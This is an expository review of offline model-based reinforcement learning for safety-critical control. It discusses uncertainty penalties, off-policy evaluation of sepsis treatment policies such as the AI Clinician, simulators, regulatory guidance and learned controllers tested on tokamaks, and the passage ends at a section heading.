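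Yu, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Sensitivity Shaping for Latent Modeling*, measured how a filter's threshold affects a robot's performance. In simulation, a robot arm had to pull the middle block out of a stack of three without dropping the top one, and the filter avoided states from which it would reject every action. They trained the model, the policy and the filter from the same fixed data. With the threshold set to accept 95% of familiar cases, the arm failed in 8.5% of 1,000 trials and left the task unfinished in 0.7%. At 90%, it failed in 4.7% and left 5.3% unfinished. At 80%, it failed in 4.6% and left 15.7% unfinished, so making the filter stricter than 90% mostly left more tasks unfinished.

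### Models that respond too weakly to the action

The same paper describes a fault that all the usual warning scores can miss. Yu, Li and colleagues trained a model on images of a simulated vehicle driving past an obstacle at constant speed. The data contained no collisions, so they included many states near the obstacle but little variety in steering there. The model therefore learned that steering has little effect near the obstacle, although the vehicle responds to steering equally everywhere. Medical records have a similar gap, because doctors avoid doses they know are dangerous.

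When the team moved the steering away from the recorded values, the model predicted almost the same next state as before, and that state resembled the recorded ones. The average score, based on distance to the nearest recorded examples, stayed below the 90% threshold for every steering change. Disagreement among the ensemble's networks sometimes fell as the steering became more unusual, because they all shared the same fault.

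Their formal condition is easiest to follow with numbers. The tacrolimus model described earlier predicted a response to a dose change that was about four times too weak. Suppose changing an action by d shifts the true outcome by d and the predicted outcome by d/4. The prediction's error is then 0.75d, but the warning score depends only on the predicted shift. If the filter allows predicted shifts of up to 0.5, it accepts changes to the action of up to 2, where the error is 1.5. The error can be this large even if the model's prediction for the original action is accurate.

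They add a term to the training objective that penalises the model when its response to the action falls below a chosen level, but only where data are plentiful. They tested the filters on a real robot trained on an hour of collision-free driving, with a random policy giving the commands. With the best score, a density estimate, safe runs rose from 90% to 100% of 50 trials. With ensemble disagreement, they rose from 15% to 75%. The training term makes the model respond more strongly but doesn't ensure that the response is correct, so it improves the warnings more than the predictions. Scoring the action directly, as CORMPO does, avoids part of the problem, because it can detect an unusual pump level whatever outcome the model predicts.

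### Does caution entrench past practice?

Penalising plans for departing from recorded treatments favours whatever doctors did before. In the dose example, the penalty leads to a recommendation of half the best dose indefinitely. It can also favour aggressive treatment. Most chemotherapy is given at the highest tolerated dose, so a conservative search would penalise lower doses as unfamiliar. Schneider and colleagues acknowledge that selection bias and unrecorded confounders could lead their method to reinforce old, possibly poor practice, and that it may miss the best treatment if that lies far from the data.

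According to *Reinforcement Learning based control of Cancer Chemotherapy treatments*, the conservative method MOPO often does not reach expert performance even when the dataset contains it, although in theory a well-tuned penalty should produce only safe improvements on past decisions.

A policy can stay near the records without copying them, by combining good decisions from different patients. Kidambi and colleagues prove that, with enough data, MOReL's policy is roughly as good as the policy that produced the records, or better. The records also contain no evidence that an untried dose of 1 is better than an untried dose of 2. A recommended dose at the edge of the data is a reason to collect data just beyond that edge, and relaxing the penalty is a poor substitute.

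### Planning without a penalty

Ni, Derman and colleagues (2026), in *Long-Horizon Model-Based Offline Reinforcement Learning Without Explicit Conservatism*, reject the penalty. They treat the networks in an ensemble as possible versions of the world and look for the policy that does best on average across them. The policy has a memory, so it can try something, observe the result and adapt.

They illustrate this with a choice between two options over 100 rounds. In the data, the first option pays out half the time and the second never appears. An agent with a strong uncertainty penalty always takes the first, even if the second is much better. Their agent tries the second briefly, then settles on whichever pays more. It loses a little if the second option is worse and gains a lot if it is better.

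Their full method, NEUBAY, also simulates much further ahead than is usual, often 64 to 512 steps. Most methods simulate a few steps and then add an estimate of all later rewards, which tends to be far too high without a penalty. With a discount of 0.99 per step, the estimate keeps 95% of its weight after five steps but only 8% after 256, so long simulations rely on it much less. They also accumulate more model error, which NEUBAY limits partly through design changes that stop predicted states from growing without bound.

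On 33 datasets of simulated robot tasks, NEUBAY set new best scores on seven, though only three of the gains were statistically significant. Its average was close to the best competing method's on one group of walking and running tasks (80.1 against 83.6) and lower on another (64.7 against 73.3). On maze tasks it averaged 28.8, against 64.9 for the best competitor that also uses a learned model. It did best when the recorded behaviour was poor or fairly varied. When the behaviour was of medium quality and varied little, it was among the best on only 3 of 15 datasets. Hospital records, with thousands of patients but only a handful of schedules, look most like this last group.

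NEUBAY is also more cautious than its description suggests. It stops a simulation when ensemble disagreement exceeds the largest value found in the data, so it depends on the same uncertainty estimates as MOPO and would miss the same errors. Unlike MOReL, it does not penalize the stop. Adding a small explicit penalty barely changed its average score on the first group of tasks, but nearly doubled the score on one dataset, from 54 to 106. A heavy penalty cut the average to 57. The team also tuned two settings per dataset by checking performance on the true system, which is common in this field but impossible for someone working offline.

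Part of the disagreement is about attitudes to risk, which no dataset can settle. Suppose the ensemble for the dose example contains the line and the curve, and the designer considers them equally likely. The dose with the best worst case is 1, which yields 1 if the curve is right and 1.5 if the line is right. The dose with the best average is 1.75, which yields 0.44 if the curve is right and 2.63 if the line is right. A doctor giving a single irreversible treatment has good reason to choose 1. A controller that can try 1.75, detect a poor response within the hour and lower the dose risks less by starting there.

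Lin, Wang and Zheng (2026) note in *Regularized Offline Policy Optimization with Posterior Hybrid Bayesian Belief* that planning for the single worst model in an ensemble is known to be too conservative. Their method instead averages over several of the worst models, giving more weight to the more pessimistic ones. The designer sets the degree of caution by choosing how many models to include. The resulting score is a lower bound on real performance, up to a small term, only if the real dynamics are almost certainly among the models in the ensemble. An ensemble of straight lines would fail this condition in the dose example, however many lines it contained.

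## How can a plan be tested before it is used?

A team working offline can't try its plan on the real system to see whether a penalty or a limit has worked. It can check how accurately the model forecasts, estimate the plan's results from past records, or run the plan in a simulator, but a harmful plan can pass any of these tests.

### Forecast accuracy

Most teams train a model to predict the next state accurately, then use it to choose actions that earn a high reward. In *Objective Mismatch in Model-based Reinforcement Learning*, Lambert, Amos and colleagues (2020) called the gap between these two aims objective mismatch. They trained 1,000 models of a cart balancing a pole and 2,400 models of a simulated running robot, and compared each model's accuracy with the reward its controller earned. Models that were more accurate on successful runs tended to earn more reward, but accuracy over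 the whole range of states and actions had no clear relationship with reward.

The team then took a cart model whose controller earned a reward of 176 and adjusted only the model's last layer, about 1% of its weights, to make the controller perform worse without reducing the model's accuracy on validation data. The reward fell to 98, while the accuracy rose slightly. This was a deliberate attack, but it shows that two models with similar validation accuracy can perform very differently when used for control.

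Lambert and colleagues also tried giving more weight in training to states near the best trajectory. This helped when data were scarce, but it requires knowing the best trajectory in advance. Models trained too close to that trajectory did worse because the controller strayed into states where they were unreliable. Wei, Lambert and colleagues surveyed the later remedies in *A Unified View on Solving Objective Mismatch in Model-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2023) and still considered the best way to train such a model an unresolved question.

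One cause of the mismatch is that some variables matter more than others. Wang, Fan and Huang (2026), in *Not All Errors Matter*, studied a small grid world in which an agent must fetch a key, open a door and reach a goal. Twelve numbers describe the state, but six of them, such as the position of a wandering object, have no effect on the task. Two of their models had almost the same total error, 0.151 and 0.152, but the one that was wrong only about irrelevant variables succeeded 97% of the time, while the one that was wrong mainly about relevant variables succeeded 37% of the time. Across 55 models, the rank correlation with success was −0.25 for total error and −0.84 for error in the relevant variables.

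The design favoured this result, because the planner ignored the irrelevant variables and the researchers knew which ones they were. When they tried to estimate each variable's importance from a learned model, the method did not work. A doctor would face the harder problem of estimating which variables matter. A sepsis model with a low average error over dozens of measurements could still be wrong about how blood pressure responds to a drug.

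One-step accuracy can also be a poor guide to how well a model plans over long distances. Singh (2026), in *The Evaluation Protocol Determines the Result*, compared three versions of a model on a two-room task, with one-step errors that differed by up to a factor of seven. The more accurate versions reached nearby goals more often, but for distant goals the two most accurate versions finished farther from the goal than an agent acting at random. The comparison used one simple task and a single training run per version. Singh also found that results from actual trials depend heavily on how the test is set up. Changing only how the goals were chosen lowered one model's success rate from 84% to 8% on the same fifty episodes.

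A large forecast error is still a good reason to reject a model, although a small one is only a weak reason to trust its plans. *How Latent Transition Geometry Matters for Planning in World Models* (2026) describes experiments that scaled down a model's response. Halving the response in one task increased the five-step error but improved success, whereas removing it increased the error and reduced success in all nine settings.

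### Estimating results from past records

Off-policy evaluation uses past records to estimate how a policy that nobody followed would have done. Gottesman, Johansson and colleagues (2018), in *Evaluating Reinforcement Learning Algorithms in Observational Health Settings*, explain its main technique, importance sampling, using records of sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. Each patient's outcome receives the weight

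w = ∏ π_e(a_t | s_t) / π_b(a_t | s_t),

where the product runs over all the decisions in the patient's record. The numerator is the probability that the new policy would choose the recorded treatment a_t in state s_t, and the denominator is the probability that the doctors would. This is a form of the inverse propensity weighting described earlier.

If the new policy recommends exactly one treatment at each step, the numerator is 1 when the doctors gave that treatment and 0 when they didn't. A single mismatch gives the patient a weight of zero, so the estimate uses only patients whose treatment matched the policy at every step. The table shows how many of 10,000 patients would match.

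| Chance that doctors agree with the policy at each step | Matching patients after 3 steps | Matching patients after 10 steps |
|---|---|---|
| 80% | 5,120 | 1,074 |
| 50% | 1,250 | 10 |
| 30% | 270 | 0.06 |

If the treatment patients received agrees with a ten-step plan 50% of the time at each step, about 1 patient in 1,000 matches the whole plan. Among 10,000 patients, that is about ten. If three of those ten died, the estimated death rate would be about 30%, and one more death would raise it to about 40%. With 30% agreement, probably none of the 10,000 patients would match.

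Gottesman and colleagues learned a policy from the records of 19,275 intensive-care patients with sepsis. Every four hours, the policy chose among 25 combinations of intravenous fluids and vasopressors, which are drugs that raise blood pressure. On average, only 25 of the 3,855 test patients had received the treatment the policy chose at every step. These patients were atypical, since their stays lasted 3.7 steps, compared with 13 for all patients. Even a policy that always chose the doctors' most common treatment matched the treatment of only 167 patients.

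Statisticians can reduce the resulting noise by dividing by the total weight, but this introduces bias. In one such estimate, never giving fluids or vasopressors appeared to be the best policy. The patients who had received neither treatment were less ill to begin with, and reweighting can't correct for this when almost no severely ill patients went untreated.

Another option is to predict the policy's results with the learned model, which gives less noisy but over-optimistic estimates. Gottesman and colleagues scored survival as +100 and death as −100, with a discount of 5% per step. The doctors' policy scored about 30, and the model's estimate for the learned policy was about 70. With stays of 13 steps, a policy that saved every patient would score only about 51. To reach 70, the learned policy would have to prevent every death and also cut stays roughly in half.

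Some researchers instead plot the death rate against the difference between the dose a patient received and the dose the policy recommended. The curve for the learned policy was U-shaped, with the fewest deaths where the two doses agreed. Gottesman and colleagues got similar curves for a policy that chose treatments at random and for one that never treated anyone, so the shape is poor evidence that a policy is good. Most of the recommended doses were tiny compared with the largest doses given, so the difference mainly measured how much the patient had received. Because sicker patients receive larger doses and die more often, deaths would tend to rise with the difference even if the policy were poor.

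### The AI Clinician

The best-known policy of this kind is the AI Clinician, which Komorowski, Celi and colleagues presented in 2018 in *The Artificial Intelligence Clinician learns optimal treatment strategies for sepsis*. According to *Quantifying the impact of AI recommendations with explanations on prescription decision making*, the AI Clinician was trained on data from 17,083 patients in Boston hospitals and sorted each four-hour block of a patient's record into one of 750 states. The team used these records to estimate the probability of moving from one state to another under each of 25 treatments, which gave them a learned flow operator with a four-hour time step. They then computed the policy that maximised expected survival at 90 days in this model.

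The AI Clinician's developers reported that its choices had a higher estimated value, on average, than the doctors' choices. In records from other hospitals, deaths were lowest among patients whose actual doses matched the AI's recommendations. This second result is weak evidence, because Gottesman and colleagues had found the same pattern for random treatment. Three of the AI Clinician's five authors also co-wrote that critique.

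Jeter, Josef and colleagues challenged the evaluation in *Does the “Artificial Intelligence Clinician” learn optimal treatment strategies for sepsis* (2019). In most of their repeated estimates, a policy of giving no drugs scored better than the doctors. According to *How Consistent are Clinicians?* (2024), they also argued that the system might recommend dangerous treatments to severely ill patients. Common treatments for these patients have consistently poor results, while rare ones can have high but noisy estimated values, which is another example of the optimizer's curse. Gottesman and colleagues had similarly found that learned policies tended to recommend minimal treatment for the sickest patients.

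Komorowski, Celi and colleagues (2019), in *Understanding the Artificial Intelligence Clinician and optimal treatment strategies for sepsis*, replied that Jeter and colleagues had used a different model and far fewer patients. They attributed the high score for giving no drugs to the estimate's reliance on the healthiest patients. They argued that the AI policy's score did not have this flaw because the policy recommended more vasopressors than doctors gave. In explaining why the no-drug score is wrong, they also conceded that the method can rank a harmful policy above the doctors. The AI policy's score could still be inflated by a milder form of the same selection effect.

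They also pointed out that they had excluded rarely used treatments. In 513 of the 750 states, more than 5% of patients had received the recommended treatment. In the other 237, 5% or fewer had received it, and even 5% is little support for a sequence of decisions. If 5% of doctors agree with the policy at each step, only 1 patient in 400 is treated as the policy recommends for two steps in a row.

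To test the transition model, Komorowski and colleagues simulated 2.5 million patient histories. The predicted death rate was 22.47%, close to the actual 22.5%. But the simulation chose treatments the way the doctors had, so the test shows that the model can forecast ordinary care, but not whether it can forecast what would happen under the AI's choices. Komorowski and colleagues described the system as a proof of concept that was "nowhere near ready" to recommend doses directly to patients.

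An easier test is to repeat the whole procedure and see whether the recommendations change. Gottesman and colleagues sorted patients into 100 groups and learned a policy, then repeated this from four other random starting points. The new policies agreed with the first on only 26% of treatment choices. Disagreement on this scale shows that arbitrary choices in the analysis determined much of the advice, though agreement would not have shown that the policy was right.

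### Checking that the weights work

Importance sampling depends on estimating how likely the doctors were to give each treatment. In the earlier hospital example, correct weights give the treated and untreated groups the same mix of severe and mild cases, which is called covariate balance. If the groups still differ in age or blood pressure after weighting, the weights are wrong and the estimated treatment effect may be wrong too.

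Spear, Pope and Sebire (2026), in *Evaluating covariate balance for long time horizon Markov decision processes*, note that medical statisticians commonly make this check but researchers seldom do so in offline studies of learned treatment policies. They applied it to a sepsis problem used in many of those studies, which has 25 treatments and up to 18 four-hour steps. Earlier studies that used continuous patient measurements had not estimated the probabilities of doctors choosing each treatment, so Spear and colleagues trained their own models to do so.

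On test data, weighting improved balance for only the first two steps, which cover eight hours of a record that can last three days. It improved balance for four steps when the analysis included only the five levels of fluids. Over the full set of treatments, the remaining standardised differences exceeded 0.25, a common limit for acceptable balance.

The usual remedies for extreme weights made balance look better without achieving it. Clipping, for example, caps the weights. If doctors agree with the policy half the time, a matching patient's weight doubles at every step and would reach 128 at step seven. With a cap of 100, every matching patient has a weight of 100 from then on. Equal weights have the same effect as no weights, so the check then shows no harm from weighting. Spear and colleagues found that dividing by the total weight fails in a similar way, because so few patients share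 any long sequence of treatments.

They conclude that the published studies' results are not statistically robust, because either the studies have a high risk of bias or the existing checks are too noisy for long treatments. The evidence comes from one dataset and their own models of the doctors' choices, so it doesn't show that every offline treatment study would fail.

Passing the check would not be enough either, because it would not rule out hidden confounding, though Spear and colleagues present it partly as a test for that. Correct weights based on the recorded variables will balance those variables whatever is missing from the records. If the hospital had recorded age but not severity, the groups could match perfectly on age while the helpful drug still looked harmful.

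### Simulators as judges

A simulator can test a plan that no patient has followed. *MedGym* (Wang, Kawano and colleagues, 2026) is a set of simulators built from hospital records. For sepsis, it contains 770 simulated patients in seven groups of 110. Each simulator combines simplified physiological equations with a neural network fitted to a single patient's record. It predicts six measurements under three treatments, after any length of time.

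The researchers used it to compare policies trained for one patient, for a cluster of similar patients and for the whole population. They scored the policies on 70 patients whose data had not contributed to the cluster and population models. With treatment changes at fixed intervals, the average organ-failure score after 96 hours (lower is better) was 5.63 for individual policies, 6.61 for cluster policies and 7.34 for population policies.

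The individual policies learned in the same simulators that later scored them, so any errors they exploited in training also raised their scores. For this reason, the researchers treat them as an ideal reference. The ranking of the cluster and population policies is more informative, but it still depends on how each simulator responds to treatment. Each patient's record contains only one course of treatment, so the simulator's response to any other course comes largely from its equations and its network's extrapolation. The researchers also refitted one patient's simulator to the first 70% of the record and found that it followed the main trends in the rest, which tests forecasting under the treatment the patient actually received.

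Testing the plan in a second model fitted to held-out patients doesn't help. In the dose example, the second model would also have been close to the line 1.5u, so the harmful dose of 2 would have passed the test. A simulator fitted to a trial that included a dose of 1.5 could have revealed the mistake, and so could an independent mechanistic model with the right equations. The digital twin used to evaluate the heart-pump policies had the same weakness as the second model, because it was built from the same records as the policies.

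*ADM-v2* (Lin, Xiao and colleagues, 2026) reduces one source of error in learned simulators by predicting several steps ahead directly instead of feeding every prediction into the next. On a standard benchmark, running complete episodes in this model gave more accurate estimates of a policy's value than other off-policy methods.

They also prove a bound on the difference between the estimated and true values. It grows with the model's error and with the difference between the new policy and the one that produced the records. Suppose each step earns at most 1, the discount factor is 0.99, and the two policies' action probabilities differ by at most 0.01. Even if the model's error is zero, the bound is 202, which is more than the largest possible total reward of 100. The estimates were far more accurate in practice than this worst-case bound, but the bound can't be used to certify a policy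 that departs noticeably from past decisions.

### Testing the advice on doctors

If a doctor makes the final decision, a test can also measure whether doctors catch bad advice. In *Safety of human-AI cooperative decision-making within intensive care*, Festor, Nagendran and colleagues (2025) put 38 intensive-care doctors in a simulated ward with a mannequin, a patient chart and a screen of AI recommendations. Each doctor chose doses for six patients with sepsis before and after seeing the advice, and said whether they would stop the recommended dose if a machine were about to give it automatically.

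The doctors stopped 83% of unsafe recommendations and 29% of safe ones. They either stopped or sought a senior opinion on 92% of the unsafe ones. The researchers had written the recommendations, so the study provides no evidence about the quality of the AI Clinician's advice. They also deliberately made the unsafe doses extreme, and doctors would probably miss more moderate errors. If the AI Clinician's advice is better than usual care, stopping safe recommendations would also mean worse treatment for some patients.

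The same research programme planned tests on wards. *AI tool for personalized sepsis treatment recommendations* describes a passive evaluation of the AI Clinician with 15 patients. *AI Clinician XP2* is the registry entry for a study of the system running in real time in intensive care, which was planned to include 64 participants and finish in June 2023. According to MedPath's *AI Clinician XP2 pilot study*, the researchers intended to ask doctors whether the suggested dose was appropriate and whether they would change their prescription. In June 2026, the registry listed the study's status as unknown and had not been updated since February 2023. *From Protocols to Phenotypes*, a review published in September 2026, found that most AI models for intensive care were still in development or validation.

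### What regulators ask for

A developer can also test a policy against a list of specific harms without estimating its overall benefit. In *Assuring the safety of AI-based clinical decision support systems*, Festor, Jia and colleagues (2022) defined four clinical hazards in sepsis treatment as part of a safety assessment of the AI Clinician. Such a test can expose known dangers but not hazards that nobody has listed.

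Standards for computational models likewise start from the intended use. ASME V&V 40, published in 2018 for models used with medical devices, requires the developer to define a context of use, meaning the role the model will play in answering a particular question. The more the model influences the decision, and the more harm a wrong decision could cause, the more evidence the developer needs to show that the model is credible. The developer must also explain why the validation tests are relevant to the intended use. In the dose example, tests at doses up to 0.5 could support forecasts for patients on those doses, but not a recommended dose of 2. The standard sets no general limit on extrapolation, so the developer has to justify each case.

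The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) used much the same framework in its 2023 guidance on computational models in applications for medical devices. That guidance covers models based on physical or biological principles and excludes stand-alone machine learning, so it fits a mechanistic model much better than a neural ODE. In January 2025, the FDA published a draft framework for AI models that support regulatory decisions about drugs. It also starts with a question and a context of use and matches the evidence to the risk. It adds that developers should keep monitoring a model, because its performance can change as its input data change.

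In 2023, the FDA issued separate guidance for devices that measure a patient and adjust treatment automatically. The agency recommends that manufacturers plan for failures such as a lost sensor signal and provide a safe fallback mode. FDA guidance isn't binding, so manufacturers can propose other ways to meet the legal requirements.

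## What happened when learned models controlled real machines?

Unlike a doctor, an engineer can run a plan on a machine, measure the result, then restart from nearly the same conditions and change only the control signal. Each run directly tests the model's prediction.

Several tests of learned models on real machines come from fusion research. A tokamak is a doughnut-shaped chamber in which magnetic fields hold a hot plasma. Each run, called a shot, lasts a few seconds, and a machine may complete dozens in a day. Operators heat and spin the plasma with beams of fast particles, heat it with microwaves, fuel it with gas and shape it with magnetic coils. If control fails, the plasma can disrupt, or suddenly collapse, which may damage the machine. Physics-based simulators reproduce the plasma's shape well but its temperature, pressure and rotation less reliably, so several teams have trained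 models of these three properties on data from past shots.

Sending an old shot's commands again may not reproduce the shot, because the chamber wall absorbs and releases particles, earlier experiments leave impurities behind, and parts break or change.

### Pressure and rotation at DIII-D

In *Offline Model-Based Reinforcement Learning for Tokamak Control* (2023), Char, Abbate and colleagues trained a model on 15,534 past shots of DIII-D, a tokamak in San Diego, to predict the plasma's state 100 milliseconds ahead. On the most recent 10% of shots, which the team held out, the model explained 46% of the variance in pressure and an average of 33% across everything it predicted. The team thinks these scores are low partly because the newer shots differ from the older ones.

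They then trained a policy in this model by reinforcement learning. The policy could set only the total power and torque of the particle beams, and every other input followed a past shot. They kept the simulated plasma within the middle 95% of recorded values. They did not penalise uncertainty, because choosing the size of the penalty would have required trials on the tokamak.

The paper reports three shots. Pressure here means the ratio of plasma pressure to magnetic pressure, and the rotation target is a difference in speed between two layers of the plasma.

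| Test | Target | Measured result |
|---|---|---|
| Fixed plan: 3.6 MW of power, 2.1 Nm of torque | Pressure 1.75, rotation difference 40 krad/s | Pressure on target; rotation difference too low, though higher than in the past shot the team used as a reference |
| Policy setting power | A series of rising pressures | Followed at first, then overshot and oscillated; the plasma disrupted |
| Policy setting torque | A series of falling rotation differences | Mostly missed |

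For the fixed plan, the measurements lay inside the model's predicted range, and the model had correctly predicted that rotation would fall short. After the second shot, the team replayed the policy in the model. Many simulated versions never reached the higher pressure, and those that did showed no overshoot or oscillation. The team later found a bug that made the beam power change by more than the policy had requested. The bug may explain the difference between the simulations and the real shot, and even a perfect model of the plasma would not have included it.

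### Avoiding a tearing instability

Tearing instabilities, in which magnetic field lines break and reconnect and the plasma loses heat, are a leading cause of disruptions. Seo, Kim and colleagues (2024), in *Avoiding fusion plasma tearing instability with deep reinforcement learning*, used a learned model of DIII-D that predicts, 25 milliseconds ahead, the pressure and the likelihood of tearing on a scale from 0 to 1. If the likelihood T is below a threshold k, the reward is the pressure. Otherwise it is k − T, which is negative. The policy is therefore trained to reach the highest pressure that keeps the predicted likelihood of tearing below k.

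The policy set the total beam power and the plasma's triangularity, a measure of how D-shaped its cross-section is. The team limited both to ranges that matched earlier experiments of the same type. The tokamak's ordinary control system turned these commands into coil currents and individual beam powers, and kept the torque at or below 1 Nm. Each training step started from a recorded plasma and covered only the next 25 milliseconds, so prediction errors could not build up.

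Under a conventional controller holding the pressure at 2.3, the plasma became unstable at 2.6 seconds and disrupted at 3.1. Policies trained with thresholds of 0.5 and 0.7 for the predicted likelihood of instability kept the plasma going until the planned end. The most cautious policy, with a threshold of 0.2, kept the predicted likelihood very low for five seconds, but then a large instability appeared and the plasma disrupted. The model forecast the instability 300 milliseconds before the disruption, and the policy tried to reduce the beam power. But the power was already at a minimum that the team had set to keep the plasma in its high-confinement state and had not included in training. Adding a safety filter to a finished policy carries the same risk, because the policy may depend on actions that the filter forbids.

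A fourth shot, with extra microwave heating, disrupted after the machine lost control of the plasma current. Seo and colleagues attribute this to a fault unrelated to the policy.

All but one of the session's earlier shots reportedly disrupted, compared with only two after the policy came into use. However, the earlier group includes shots in which tearing began before the policy switched on. Every shot in the controlled group had therefore already survived the early phase, so the comparison makes the policy look better than it should.

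The team also found that the controlled shots were away from the centre of the training data but not far outside it. This check compared input ranges, so it could have missed unfamiliar combinations of inputs like those in the weather tests.

*Enabling Integrated AI Control on DIII-D* (2025) describes a later controller that uses machine learning for a smaller part of the task. A learned predictor takes 0.6 milliseconds to estimate the risk of tearing, and a control scheme based on known physics then steers the mirror that aims the microwaves.

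### Correcting the model between shots

A tokamak may change during a day, and a few new shots are too little data to retrain a large network. Sonker, Capone and colleagues (2025), in *Multi-Timescale Dynamics Model Bayesian Optimization for Plasma Stabilization in Tokamaks*, left their network unchanged and added a small statistical model that learns its errors. Suppose the network predicts that a certain heating pattern will keep the plasma stable for four seconds, but tearing begins after two. The added model then lowers the network's predictions by up to two seconds for similar heating patterns and pressures, and barely changes its predictions for very different ones.

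The method chooses the pattern that maximises predicted stable time plus a bonus for uncertainty. A conservative optimiser would subtract the uncertainty term, but here a poor choice usually spoils one shot and still provides information. Such free exploration may not be possible on larger reactors. Seo and colleagues note that even a few disruptions could irreversibly damage components of ITER, the large tokamak that 35 nations are building.

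In a two-hour session at DIII-D, the team varied only the microwave heating, which they fixed before each shot. Four of the eight shots avoided tearing. In 61 similar past shots where people had chosen the heating by hand, 47 (77%) had tearing. If the method were no better than the manual choices, four or more successes in eight would occur about 9% of the time. There was no clear sign of learning during the session, with two successes in the first four shots and two in the last four, though the pressure targets varied.

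### Predictions made before the shot

At the end of a shot, operators ramp down the plasma current, which often brings the plasma close to several stability limits at once. Even a small step beyond past experience can make disruptions much more common. At the Joint European Torus, raising the current by about 15% increased the share of disrupted shots from about 20% to 50%. *Learning Plasma Dynamics and Robust Rampdown Trajectories with Predict-First Experiments at TCV* (Wang, Pau and colleagues, 2025) cites this example and describes a similar step on TCV, a tokamak in Lausanne.

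The team used a hybrid model that combines known balance equations for energy and particles with neural networks for the uncertain terms. A standard type of formula gives the rate at which heat and particles escape, and a network can adjust that rate by at most 25% in either direction. They trained the model on 311 rampdowns, nearly all at low performance. Only five were near the high-pressure, high-density conditions they wanted, and all five were incomplete.

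The optimiser chose how the current, the beam power and two measures of the plasma's shape should change over time. It tested each plan on many simulated plasmas with different starting states and constants, and added a penalty if more than 5% crossed a stability limit. The team then programmed the result into TCV's control system as a fixed plan.

The starting current was 140 kiloamperes (kA), and the goal was to get down to 40 kA and 0.5 kilojoules of stored energy without a disruption. The original rampdown had disrupted at about 80 kA and 4 kilojoules. The experiment took nine shots:

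- The first optimised shot reached the goal before disrupting, but an old software fault had spoiled control of the plasma's shape. The next two shots went into fixing it.
- The fourth shot disrupted. A small error in the gap between the plasma and the inner wall had made the plasma's vertical instability grow about ten times faster.
- The team added random gap errors to the simulations and computed a new plan. A later shot had similar gap errors but stayed stable. All five remaining shots ended at low current and energy.

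The last two of these tested extrapolation. The team raised the starting current to 170 kA, about 20% higher, and recorded its predictions in advance. No earlier TCV rampdown had combined this current with such high pressure and density. Both shots ended successfully. In one, the measurements mostly stayed within the predicted range. In the other, the plasma moved further from the predictions because the beam lost power and a tearing instability was already present at the start.

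This is good evidence for a modest extrapolation. The plasma combined a current of 170 kA with high pressure and density, and that combination was new. The current alone probably was not, since the team fine-tuned the model on a subset of 44 shots at or below 200 kA, which implies that other shots had higher currents. Over the whole experiment, stored energy at the end of the plasma was significantly lower than in the five earlier high-performance shots. The improvement in current was significant only when the two shots affected by the software fault were excluded. Wang and colleagues urge caution because there were few shots and the machine's behavior drifts. They also suggest that a human expert with access to the simulator might have found similar plans.

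### Results from 2026

The newest DIII-D experiments try to control a whole profile, meaning the value of a quantity at every point from the plasma's centre to its edge. In *Offline Reinforcement Learning for Rotation Profile Control in Tokamaks*, Sonker, Farre Kaga and colleagues (2026) trained a model on about 18,000 past shots. Their policy set beam power, beam torque, gas and microwave heating.

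In the model, the rotation followed its targets closely. In the one tokamak shot the team reports, the policy moved the rotation in the right direction when the targets changed, but a steady offset remained. The team mainly blames a difference in measurements, because the model had learned from smooth profiles that software reconstructs after a shot, while the policy had to act on fast, noisy estimates during one. The model also left out delays in the machine's response, and both the microwave sources and the beams had faults during the session.

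The same paper compares 13 methods, and ordinary reinforcement learning without an uncertainty penalty had the lowest error, 29.5 against 84.6 for MOPO. This doesn't settle whether penalties help, because the methods were compared in the learned model, where a test can show the performance lost to a penalty but not the protection it may give against the model's errors.

In *Dynamics-Informed Adaptive Offline RL for Real-Time Tokamak Plasma Control* (November 2026), Sonker, Hu and colleagues addressed the measurement problem by training a second network to convert the smooth profiles into realistic noisy ones, which they gave to the policy during training. In simulated tests on noisy profiles, the average score for rotation was −405 with this training and −1,032 without it (higher is better). The policy also received a summary of the shot so far from a recurrent network, because two plasmas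 that look alike at one moment can develop differently.

The team ran the final policies in two shots, one controlling rotation and the other electron temperature. The typical rotation error was 27 km/s against an average target of 139 km/s, or about 20%. The typical temperature error was 0.72 keV against an average target of 1.40 keV, or 52%, and the plasma was too hot by 0.56 keV on average. The temperature was already rising steeply when the policy took over. No other controller ran under the same conditions, so the shots show that the method works in real time but not that it is better than the alternatives.

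The team used a policy instead of model predictive control because planning was too slow. In simulation, a planner looking five steps ahead controlled rotation almost as well as the policy, scoring −304 against −299. But each decision took the planner 42 milliseconds, longer than the model's 20-millisecond time step, while the policy needed 0.29 milliseconds.

### What kept the controllers near their data

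None of the learned controllers had free use of the whole machine.

| Experiment | What the learned system set | What else constrained the shot | Updates during the experiment |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pressure and rotation (2023) | Beam power or torque | Other inputs mostly from a past shot | None reported |
| Tearing avoidance (2024) | Beam power and triangularity | Fixed ranges, a torque cap, minimum beam power | None reported |
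| Microwave heating (2025) | Heating pattern, fixed for each shot | Ordinary feedback control of pressure | Correction after each shot |
| TCV rampdown (2025) | Current, beam power, two shape measures | Penalties at known stability limits | Retraining after four of the nine shots |
| Profile control (2026) | Beams, gas and microwaves | Training targets from past shots in the same session | None reported |

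Limiting the actions served much of the purpose of an uncertainty penalty. The 2023 and 2026 DIII-D policies were trained without such a penalty, but they could adjust only a few inputs, and the rest of each shot stayed close to one that operators had already run. Because of these limits, the experiments provide little evidence about how a learned model would perform if it could design a shot from scratch.

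Fast feedback helped but was not essential. The TCV rampdowns and the microwave patterns were fixed plans, and they worked in some difficult shots. Instead of fast feedback, the TCV team relied on preparing for errors in advance and on retraining. Its clearest improvement came when it also prepared for the error that had just caused a disruption.

Adding general noise may not have the same benefit. In *From Forecasting to Feedback*, Shi, Ding and colleagues (2026) trained policies in learned models and tested them in a physics-based simulator of EXL-50U, a tokamak in China. Policies trained with random noise in their actions completed 5 of 24 tests, while those trained without it completed 19. The team trained only one policy for each setting, so the size of the gap is uncertain.

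Their work also suggests why a varied archive matters. With data from a single set of physical conditions and a single target current, a tenfold increase in simulated shots cut the model's error on similar shots from 0.345 to 0.135, but raised it on unfamiliar ones from 0.960 to 1.060. When both the conditions and the current varied, the same increase cut the average error across all test conditions from 0.528 to 0.381. Better forecasts didn't guarantee better control, since the policy from the most varied data lasted 90.5% of the test on average, while one from a less accurate model lasted 99%.

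Engineers can also collect varied data on purpose. According to Wang and colleagues, aircraft control and flight simulation rely mainly on models fitted to flight-test data, often simple linear ones, rather than on airflow calculations.

The tokamak archives also had the advantage of containing many failures. A model can learn from the 47 past shots with tearing which conditions are dangerous, whereas the driving data that Yu, Li and colleagues used for their robot contained no collisions.

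## What has been shown in people?

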